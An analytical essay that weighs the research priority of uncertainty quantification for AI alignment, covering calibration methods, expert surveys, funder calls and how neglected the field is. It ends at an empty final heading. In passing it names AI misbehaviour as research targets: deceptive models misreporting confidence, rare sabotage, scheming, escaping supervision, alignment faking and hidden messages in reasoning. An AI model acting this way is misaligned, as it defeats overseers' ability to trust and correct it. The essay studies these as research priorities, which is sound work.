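# How much priority uncertainty quantification deserves in AI alignment research

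## What is uncertainty quantification, and how is a research field's priority judged?

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to estimate the probability that a machine learning model's output is wrong. The estimate might appear as a percentage beside a chatbot's answer, or trigger an alarm in a self-driving car that has met conditions it cannot handle. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and a model that pursues other goals is misaligned. People who care about alignment disagree about how much of their effort should go into uncertainty quantification, and their published ratings of the field differ.

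Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the aim of uncertainty quantification as systems that "know what they don't know". They give the example of a classifier that estimates the chance of retinal disease from a scan of a patient's eye. If it reported only a verdict, scans scored at 0.1% and at 30% would both come out as "probably healthy", but a doctor deciding on further tests would probably treat the two patients differently.

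Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act on such an estimate in more ways. A system can decline to answer or say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds three other responses: revising an answer that the source documents may not support, asking the user to clarify, and rechecking the reasoning. The right response depends on the source of the doubt. If a request has two possible readings, the system should ask the user which is meant, but if the model lacks knowledge, it should search or hand the question to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single number alone cannot distinguish these cases.

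### The main families of method

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Getting this stated confidence takes almost no extra computation and works even when outsiders can see only the model's text, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers. If the developer allows more access, researchers can instead read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

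Another approach asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers agree. The better versions compare meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two methods of this kind performed best overall in the experiments in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), although results varied by task. Measuring agreement doesn't detect confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question.

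Trained predictors of correctness look inside the model. Researchers record its internal activity as it answers, label the answers right or wrong, and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to tell them apart. In the Qwen example the internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty even though the answers agreed, so a probe might have caught the error. Probes need access to the model's internals, and it is unclear how far they carry over to new kinds of task. In a corpus of 120 papers, Lin and colleagues found no test of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's actions are correct. (An agent is a model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser.)

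An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Bayesian methods replace each of a network's fixed parameters with a probability distribution and use these distributions to calculate how uncertain a prediction is. Rudner and Toner note that the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, and that exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for modern networks, so researchers use approximations that lack the theoretical guarantee.

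Conformal prediction returns a set or range of answers that is guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A wider range indicates more uncertainty, so a forecast of 82–88°F is less certain than one of 83–85°F. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the cases researchers used to set the range. Unfamiliar conditions break that assumption, often without visible signs.

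These methods do not all measure the same thing. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, criticize researchers for computing one quantity and using it to support claims about another, such as treating variation among a model's outputs as a measure of its ignorance. Confidence is a narrower term than uncertainty. It means the probability that an answer is right, as stated by the model or assigned by a method, so researchers can check it against results.

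### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 20 points, and the model is overconfident. Suppose it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, a gap of 5 points. Its calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here comes to 12.5 points. In general:

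calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Each group, or "bin", contains answers with similar confidence. Lin and colleagues warn that how researchers draw the bins can affect the result enough to change which of two methods looks better.

A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. If it gets 95 of 100 questions right but assigns 60% confidence to each answer, its calibration error is 35 percentage points. A model that gets only 30 of 100 very hard questions right has no calibration error if it assigns 30% confidence to each answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help users find its wrong answers. For example, a model with 70% accuracy could assign 70% confidence to every answer. Researchers therefore also check whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, and some measures, such as the Brier score,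 combine this with calibration.

For the same reason, a model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at expressing doubt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models of several sizes on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models had lower calibration error only because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which barely changed. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing, yet its median confidence was at least 80%.

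For agents, good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which both steps succeed only if the same coin flip lands heads. Confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of finishing the task, when the true chance is 50%. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the true chance is zero.

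The same tools apply to systems that check other systems. Evaluator uncertainty concerns how far people can trust the verdict that a test, judge or monitor gives about a model.

### Calibration, honesty and truthfulness

Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. Truthfulness means saying what is true, which a model can do reliably only if it has accurate beliefs and reports them honestly. Deception means causing someone to believe something false by saying or implying what one does not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

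A model that sincerely and correctly answers a series of arithmetic questions, but gives only 60% confidence in each answer, is honest and truthful but poorly calibrated. A model can also be honest and calibrated when it says something false. For example, a model trained before an election might name the previous mayor as the current one with 80% confidence, when 80% of its answers at that confidence level are right.

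A dishonest answer is usually also untrue, because the model has an accurate belief and states something else. It is true only by accident. Suppose a model believes that a bridge is closed and tells a driver it is open in order to mislead, but the bridge has just reopened. The answer is dishonest but true, and a model that gives one such answer can still be well calibrated overall.

Ren and colleagues tested for this. They gave models prompts containing a reason to lie about some fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally. They measured honesty by comparing the two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show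 that more knowledgeable models can be less honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between dishonesty (stating something "believed" to be false) and incompetence (stating a falsehood assessed to be true). It adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot find out what a model assesses to be true.

A good estimate also has to reach the user. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every reply as "The answer is X." The model is perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who reads only its replies will be misled 30% of the time.

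### Judging priority at the margin

The dispute over uncertainty quantification is about whether the next researcher or grant should go to it. Hardly anyone involved denies that reliable confidence estimates would be good to have, but a field can be valuable and still be a poor place to add people or money.

A research field's priority is usually judged by three criteria. Importance is how much harm people would avoid if they solved the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives compared with what it could use. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies all three to AI safety "on the margin". Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, includes neglectedness and tractability among its criteria and looks in particular at whether other major philanthropists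 already support a cause.

The career-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the criteria so that they multiply:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra person)

Suppose a complete solution to a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, and doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem, or 10 units. If 500 people already work on it, one more raises total effort by 0.2% and contributes about 0.02 units. If only five people work on it, one more raises total effort by 20% and contributes about 2 units, a hundred times as much. We can expect such diminishing returns because people take the best opportunities first.

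80,000 Hours also describes several ways the calculation can mislead, all of which apply to uncertainty research. Neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, and they may have ignored it because progress is very hard. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "uncertainty quantification" as a whole may look crowded while "confidence estimates for agents in unfamiliar conditions" looks open. Much useful effort can also be indirect. For example, an engineer whose job is to make a chatbot invent fewer facts may advance the field without joining it. Hendrycks and Mazeika count measurable benchmarks as a sign of tractability, but observe that good benchmarks also attract large research efforts, which makes a problem less neglected.

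Counterfactual impact and differential progress also help in judging priority. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. If a grant pays for a method that a company would have published six months later, the grant has brought the method forward by only six months, however good it is. Differential progress is progress that improves safety more than it improves general capability. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, propose a wider version of this idea as a guide for governments and philanthropists who fund research on risky technologies.

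Within AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two because higher accuracy makes a model more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) similarly warns that developers can advertise the effects of training a larger model as progress on safety. The drop in the small models' calibration error would be an example, since it came from their higher accuracy.

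### The case for and the case against

Supporters of more uncertainty work argue that people who operate AI systems need reliable confidence estimates. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators learn to ignore unreliable dials, and so miss the warning of an accident. Supporters consider the field partly neglected, and can cite Rudner and Toner, who call the reliability of uncertainty estimates under new conditions important and relatively underexplored. Supporters argue that better calibration helps safety more than capability, because it lets people judge when to rely on a model without improving the model's answers. They also see it as a foundation for honest AI, because a model that cannot estimate how likely it is to be right cannot report that likelihood honestly. Oversight would improve if human overseers and the automated monitors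 that assist them could identify which of their own verdicts are uncertain.

Critics reply that the field already has plenty of support. Rudner and Toner themselves call uncertainty quantification "widely studied", universities fund it as ordinary machine learning, and companies have a commercial reason to want products whose errors customers can anticipate. On this view, an alignment grant mostly pays for work that would have happened anyway. The critics' other objection doesn't depend on funding. A deceptive model may estimate its own reliability very well but misreport it, and a model with the wrong goals may pursue them with perfectly calibrated confidence. Researchers who worry most about those two dangers would rather spend scarce time and money on methods that target them directly.

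## How highly do researchers and funders rank uncertainty work?

Researchers who have rated uncertainty quantification alongside other safety topics tend to consider it worthwhile but rank it below work on deception. These ratings come from only four respondents in a 2025 survey and two authors in 2022. Funders' calls for proposals are a better guide to where money might go. In them, funders more often request work on estimating the probability that a model will misbehave than work on models that can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

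### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, starting with researchers who were first authors on papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. About half worked in universities, and most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profits.

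Respondents read two claims about each area and marked their agreement from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The importance claim was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability claim was that about $10 million of additional targeted investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

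promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The ranking excludes 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. Uncertainty quantification came 35th of the remaining 76, tied with defending against poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). The table compares it with the other four areas in the robustness category and with two areas that deal more directly with deception and hidden knowledge.

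| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Place in list | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models (robustness) | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Uncertainty quantification (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 35 | 4 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 | 4 |
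| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 | 8 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections (robustness) | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations (robustness) | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 | 4 |

Evaluating deception and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) scored a full point higher than uncertainty quantification on importance and half a point higher on tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report) also scored higher on importance, and it ranks slightly below uncertainty quantification only because its raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. A funder with more money or patience could reasonably rank it above uncertainty quantification.

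With four raters, one person's answers can change an area's rank a lot. If one of the four had answered a point higher on both questions, uncertainty quantification would have scored 16 and tied for 19th. If the same person had answered a point lower on both, it would have scored 12.25 and come 50th. The survey therefore supports only a ranking somewhere in the middle. The lead over eliciting latent knowledge would disappear if one of that area's eight raters had rated it a point higher. The gap with deception evaluations would remain even if one rater of each area had changed both answers by a point in the direction that narrows it.

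Respondents also chose which of 20 categories to rate, based on their expertise, and then rated the areas within those categories. Different people may therefore have rated uncertainty quantification and deception evaluations, and a group of enthusiasts could have raised the scores of its whole category. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

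Comparisons within a category avoid some of this problem. Each of the five robustness areas had four raters, presumably the same four people. They ranked uncertainty quantification below control mechanisms (ways to use a model safely without trusting it) but above defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). In this very small sample, robustness specialists rated uncertainty research fairly well compared with the alternatives in their field.

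Respondents were not asked directly about neglectedness. The tractability question partly covers it because it concerns additional money, and a respondent who thought the field was crowded might have expected another $10 million to add little. But respondents did not have to consider whether universities or companies would make the same advances anyway, so a high score is compatible with a low counterfactual impact.

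The result also depends on how O'Brien and colleagues defined the research areas. Their description of uncertainty quantification named ensembles, conformal prediction and Bayesian methods, but did not mention abstention or the confidence a chatbot states in words. Other uncertainty work fell under different headings. "Transparency", which includes communicating uncertainty to users, ranked 29th. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which includes safety systems built around Bayesian estimates, ranked 45th, and its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area. Both headings cover much else, so their scores are weak evidence of how highly the raters valued uncertainty work.

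Supporters could also argue that the survey undervalues uncertainty methods by treating them as a separate topic. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with a promise score of 19.70 and unusually strong agreement among nine raters, and research on monitors that flag their own doubtful verdicts might count as oversight. This is a fair point about how the survey divides the field, but it supports funding uncertainty methods for monitors and agents much more than it supports funding the topic as a whole.

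### The 2022 ratings

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks rated research areas in a series of posts on what they call Pragmatic AI Safety. They judged each area by how much the work could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, and gave it one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The ratings are only two people's opinions, but Woodside and Hendrycks give reasons for each one and, unlike the 2025 survey, rate neglectedness.

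"Interpretable uncertainty" got two dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. The area covers calibration and ways to make a model's uncertainty easier for people to understand. Honest AI got three, three and two, so most of the difference between the two areas is in neglectedness.

To argue that the work is important, they use the comparison with a chemical plant's dials that Hendrycks also made with Mazeika. They add that calibrated confidence could help operators decide when to override a model, and that engineers could use it to trigger a cautious fallback. Another of their arguments is more directly about goals. Suppose developers train one model to score outcomes by human values and another to seek high scores. Many ethical questions are unresolved, so the scoring model should be uncertain about them. If it is sure of a mistaken view, the other model may pursue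 that view to an extreme.

Woodside and Hendrycks gave the area only one dot for neglectedness because many people already worked on it. They guessed that about three times as many worked on it as on detecting anomalies. They did consider some parts neglected, including calibration when an adversary is trying to mislead the model and richer forms of output, such as a forecast that an event has a 60% chance if some other event occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. As evidence of tractability, they cited steady progress and projects that were ready to start.

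They also list two criticisms of the area, which they don't necessarily share. One is that better uncertainty estimates help human operators and inspectors but do "not directly reduce inherent hazards", such as a model pursuing the wrong goals. The other is that many of the benefits are indirect or depend on how people and institutions respond, and some critics would support only work with a direct effect.

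The point about inherent hazards is correct, but it can't explain the lower rating by itself. Woodside and Hendrycks list nearly the same criticism of anomaly detection, that it finds problems without removing their cause, and still give that area three dots for importance. They also report that researchers had tested honest AI in contrived situations where they goaded models into lying, that the tools were fragile, and that a future model that understood its situation might get around them. They rate honest AI highly because of how much a solution would be worth. If models were completely honest, it would be far harder for them to deceive people about their plans.

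The 2022 ratings are a poor guide to priorities today, for two reasons. Woodside and Hendrycks expected honest AI to become less neglected soon, because it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in the idea. If they were right, the largest part of honest AI's lead has shrunk. The order of importance also differs between the 2022 ratings and the 2025 survey. Woodside and Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes) three dots for importance and uncertainty two. In the 2025 survey, the robustness specialists rated robustness half a point less important than uncertainty quantification, although they described robustness more narrowly. With so few raters, it is hard to tell whether opinion changed or different people disagreed.

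### What funders ask for

Funders use "uncertainty" for at least two kinds of work. In one kind, which calibration research usually studies, a model estimates how likely its own answer is to be wrong. In another, testers estimate how likely a model is to do something dangerous and how far to trust their own tests. Funders have mostly sought the work on testing in recent calls for proposals, so a call that mentions uncertainty doesn't always support work on better-calibrated answers.

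In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. None has "uncertainty" or "calibration" in its name. The closest is "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", one of eight areas that the funder starred as favourites. Researchers in this area would use a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of a particular bad output that is too rare to find by sampling.

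Rare failures matter because ordinary testing misses them. Suppose a model sabotages one task in ten million. A test of 10,000 random tasks has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but over 100 million tasks the model would commit sabotage about ten times. Calibrated answers to factual questions would not reveal the sabotage. Most of the other starred areas also deal with hidden or deliberate misbehaviour, including models that pretend to share their developers' goals during training and models that hide messages in their written reasoning.

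The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives uncertainty its own heading, "Probabilistic methods", among the areas in which it invites proposals for its Alignment Project. The project funds research on risks from misaligned AI. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for it: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

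AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* begins with the same problem of rare failures. A model trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where it predicted that its overseers wouldn't notice, so AISI wants ways to estimate the probability of such misbehavior. AISI also asks whether researchers could use information inside a model to construct situations where it would act maliciously.

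AISI's other requests concern systems that are not yet mature. It wants Bayesian methods for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would track its uncertainty explicitly and let people query its beliefs. Open problems include choosing the system's starting assumptions, checking that its sampling methods work, and comparing its honesty with that of existing models. AISI is also interested in models that reason in formal or partly formal language and update their uncertainty about each hypothesis. An overseer can check numbered claims and defined terms more easily than ordinary language, which is ambiguous and which a model can use to mislead.

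This is the clearest sign that an alignment funder considers some uncertainty work relevant to deception and misalignment. It offers less support for the field that O'Brien and colleagues described to their respondents. Scientist AI is closely connected to calibration because it would need good probability estimates. But a project that only made a chatbot's percentages more accurate would not obviously fit any of AISI's three requests.

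In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences lists "Tail risk and uncertainty quantification" as one of eight sub-questions about how to evaluate AI systems. It asks whether researchers can estimate the probability of serious failures that may never appear in a test, and how they should communicate uncertainty about a model's safety to people who must decide with incomplete information. Both questions concern the evaluators' uncertainty about the model. For example, if testers see no sabotage in 1,000 random trials, they can rule out only sabotage rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A decision-maker who hears only that the model passed would not know that a lower rate is still possible.

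Schmidt Sciences mentions uncertainty in two other places, asking when models behave as if they have internal representations of beliefs, values, uncertainty and goals, and how a model should act when it is unclear which values apply. The second question resembles Woodside and Hendrycks's argument about a model that scores outcomes by human values. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another, for projects of one to three years. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes proposals that do not match a listed question, so researchers with a good case for calibration could have applied.

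*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out priorities that its contributors hope will inform funding. The 2025 edition's section on metrology, the science of measurement, described better measurement as a way to reduce both uncertainty about AI risks and the need for large safety margins. The document also called for estimates of how likely each promising method of controlling AI is to succeed.

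In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised the list with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Their table of contents has no heading for uncertainty or calibration, and metrology no longer has its own section. Their section on truthfulness and honesty covers false statements and strategic lying but does not mention calibration. They suggest reducing false statements through better training data and systems that cite references.

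Bengio and colleagues also include uncertainty elsewhere in their list, as a property of safety guarantees. They want methods that put a numerical limit on the probability of dangerous behaviour, comparable to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but they acknowledge that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind for the most advanced models. They also warn that a model might behave worse than it did in any test. They include Scientist AI here too, as a guardrail that would estimate whether an agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule.

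Coefficient Giving listed calibration, in the ordinary sense, as a sub-question in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The funder was interested in stated probabilities and in ways to measure the confidence a model shows when it refuses to answer, defers to another source or asks a clarifying question. It described calibration, along with transparency and "alignment with truth", as "central to mitigating catastrophic risk".

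The call had much less funding, however. The funder's forecasting team ran it and planned to give $8–10 million in total, probably mostly for forecasting. Applications closed in February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It did not present this as a judgment on calibration, but researchers lost a source of funding that had explicitly invited such work.

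A funder may leave a topic out of a call without thinking it unimportant. Open Philanthropy cautioned that its 21 areas reflected what its staff knew well and were not meant to list the most important problems. AISI warns that the amount of detail it gives on a subject does not indicate the subject's priority. A funder may also omit a topic it considers important because it believes others are funding it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement with that funder's technical safety team, lists writing assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grants as part of the work.

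## Is uncertainty research neglected?

Uncertainty research as a whole is not neglected. Universities, governments and companies put a lot of effort into estimating when language models are wrong, and that effort is growing. But little of this work is labelled as alignment research, and some parts that matter to alignment seem to get much less attention. The part most likely to be neglected is evaluator uncertainty, which is how far people can trust the results of a test, judge or monitor.

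### How much work exists

Complete yearly counts of papers on uncertainty in language models are hard to find, so we have to judge the field's size from indirect signs, such as the number of reviews. Liang and colleagues compare 17 earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers. Thirteen date from 2024 or later, and ten cover language models or agents built on them. Researchers rarely write that many overviews of a field with few papers.

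Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, compare 13 related reviews, probably including some of the same ones. They still describe their own as among the first to cover both uncertainty and calibration for language models systematically, and they say only five of the 13 fully cover uncertainty in these models. They also describe efforts to adapt older uncertainty methods to language models as limited. Review authors have a reason to stress the gap their review fills, and this gap is fairly narrow.

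Paper counts are available for a related topic, hallucination, which is the production of plausible but false or unsupported content. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found five papers on hallucination in computer code from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from the first half of 2025, as well as 12 surveys of hallucination in ordinary language from 2024 alone. Much uncertainty research aims to detect hallucinations, so these figures suggest that uncertainty research is growing fast too, but they don't measure it directly.

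The field also has its own workshop, UncertaiNLP, held alongside a major conference on language processing. *Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP)* lists 14 papers for 2024 and 28 for 2025. Both totals seem to include the volume's introduction, because the organisers report accepting 27 papers from 50 submissions in 2025 (UncertaiNLP, 2025). They took the near doubling as a sign of the field's rapid growth. The next workshop was scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest (UncertaiNLP, *The 3rd Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP @ EMNLP 2026*).

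Engineers can download software that implements these methods. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free package from the American healthcare company CVS Health that includes 18 ways to score an answer from repeated sampling or word probabilities. It can also use other models to judge the answer. The paper names several competing tools, including LM-Polygraph, which also has a large collection of methods.

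Public money supports the field too. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving the Rochester Institute of Technology $173,777 between September 2025 and August 2027 under *CRII* award 2451460. The project extends calibration to models that process images and video, because NSF says current systems can be "confidently incorrect". An NSF *CAREER* award of $499,728 supports work on hallucination in models that handle several kinds of media. NSF has also awarded $600,000 for a project that includes training models that combine images and text to abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

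These three awards total about $1.27 million, much less than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call for safety research. But they are only examples, and NSF is one of many public funders. Abbasli and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge support from programmes in Singapore, Japan and Beijing. None of the three NSF projects is only about text, so they are better evidence of public funders' interest in uncertainty generally than of spending on chatbots.

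### Comparison with alignment research

The most useful figures for alignment come from a catalogue of technical safety research covering the year to the end of November 2025. Its compilers sorted about 700 alignment papers and forum posts into research agendas and estimated the number of full-time staff working on many of them. The table shows the agendas most relevant to the dispute over uncertainty.

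| Research agenda | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of untrusted models | 22 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Evaluating deception | 13 | 30–80 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 11 | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |
| Evaluating scheming | 7 | 30–60 |
| Predicting when new inputs will cause extreme behaviour | 5 | 1–10 |
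| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |

The ranges are wide because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Even so, the numbers are small. The four agendas on deception, scheming and latent knowledge together have 40 listed papers and posts and 90 to 230 staff, some of whom may be counted more than once. The UncertaiNLP workshop accepted 27 papers in 2025. The comparison is loose, since workshop papers can be minor and the catalogue is selective. But the workshop published only a small part of the year's uncertainty research, while the catalogue was meant to cover alignment as a whole.

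No agenda in the catalogue is devoted to uncertainty quantification or calibration. The closest are Scientist AI and the attempts to predict extreme behaviour, which include estimating the probability of rare failures. Another agenda, on AI assistants that learn what people want, treats human preferences as uncertain.

The heading may be missing because the compilers were looking for work aimed at highly capable future systems and considered calibration part of ordinary machine learning. Supporters could instead take its absence as evidence of neglect, but the first explanation is simpler. If it is right, the gap reflects who does uncertainty research and how they describe it, not how much of it there is. Many people do this research, but few do it in the name of alignment.

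### Why a large count of papers found a gap

One study of research output seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and named hallucination among the significant research gaps. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

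Strauss and colleagues kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "evaluation", "robustness" or "trust", which removed about half. They then had an OpenAI model check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability. A model assigned each of the 1,178 papers that passed to one of eight categories, none of which was specifically for uncertainty.

The finding about hallucination came from a separate keyword search of the full set of papers. Strauss and colleagues searched for terms such as "hallucinations", "factual error" and "coding errors" to find work on a risk area they called "accuracy". They found 28 papers from the universities (about 0.8% of their output) and 24 from the companies (about 1.6%), crediting each institution only for its share of a paper's authors.

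These numbers could be accurate even if the academic field is crowded. The search terms did not include "uncertainty", "calibration", "confidence" or "abstention", so the count could have missed a paper on better confidence estimates unless it also used one of the chosen terms for errors or hallucinations. The sample also leaves out most of the world's universities and nearly all of its companies. It would have excluded the review by Abbasli and colleagues, most of whom work in China, Japan or Singapore, and the CVS Health software, even if they had appeared in time.

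Strauss and colleagues were also asking a different question, namely how AI products fail after release, when people rely on them in medicine, finance or law. They argue that outside researchers can't study this properly without access to companies' usage logs and incident reports. A typical uncertainty paper tests a method on public sets of questions with known answers. Even hundreds of such papers can provide very little evidence about how often a deployed chatbot misleads its users, or whether a displayed confidence score would have helped them.

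Accuracy also had by far the most company papers of the eight risk areas, followed by medicine and finance with nine each. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers neglect deployed systems, but weak evidence that they neglect uncertainty methods.

### Whether academic work should count

If most uncertainty research happens outside the alignment community, how neglected it is depends on how much of that outside work helps with alignment. Gavin Leech considered AI safety as a whole in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He argued that people who called the field neglected had counted only those who worked on it explicitly, and had missed academics in neighbouring areas such as robustness and transparency, who might contribute as much in total.

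The argument has two links. Some work on making models more capable also makes today's systems safer, and some work on today's systems will help with much more advanced ones. Leech combined them in a formula:

relevant share of AI research = (capability share × part that overlaps with short-term safety × part of short-term safety that helps in the long term) + (short-term safety share × part that helps in the long term)

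Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Suppose there are 90,000, of whom 90% work on capability and 5% on short-term safety. Suppose also that 5% of capability work overlaps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term. These percentages are invented. Under these assumptions, 0.95% of the researchers, or 855 people, do short-term safety work that helps in the long term.

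Leech then assumed that neighbouring work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the 855 people would be equivalent to 171 direct researchers. A round-up of safety research published in 2019 included about 110 researchers. Leech had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular estimates. Leech still thought AI safety was highly neglected relative to its importance.

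The objections in the comments are mostly about the discount. One commenter gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, and thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems. They guessed that explicit safety researchers had done about 70% of the useful work. In the example above, the 855 academics would have contributed as much as 47 direct researchers, which implies a discount of nearly 95%. Another commenter thought that lacking the right motivation might reduce useful work by only 10%, but would not have been surprised by 98%. At 98%, the academics would contribute as much as 17 direct researchers.

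Leech had also listed nine examples of useful academic work from about two decades, but judged two results from the explicit safety community in 2019 alone more significant. The first commenter pointed out that this fits badly with the claim that the two groups contribute similar amounts. Leech replied that the nine were only convenient examples.

Another objection was that almost any cause looks less neglected if we count neighbouring fields. Many academics study animals, for example, but animal welfare is still neglected. Leech answered that the absolute amount of outside help still matters to people planning what to do, even if counting it doesn't change the ranking of causes.

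Leech's case is stronger for uncertainty research than for AI safety in general, because supporters of more funding say that ordinary calibration work is useful for alignment. If they are right, the discount for relevance should be small, and the large academic effort counts almost in full. If the discount should be large, the academic effort counts for little, but a grant for more of the same work would also achieve little. Supporters can avoid this dilemma only by pointing to uncertainty work that matters to alignment and that academics are not already doing.

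Counting only the people who work on uncertainty for alignment's sake does not help either. 80,000 Hours usually counts only this direct effort when it scores neglectedness, but corrects for indirect effort when it scores tractability. Suppose 20 people work on uncertainty because of alignment and 1,980 do equally useful work for other reasons. One more person raises the direct effort by 5% but the total by only 0.05%. That person adds the same amount of progress under either count, because doubling the direct effort would add only 20 people to a field of 2,000 and so gets a lower tractability score. Counting only the 20 people for neglectedness without correcting tractability would overstate the value of adding one more.

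### The neglected parts

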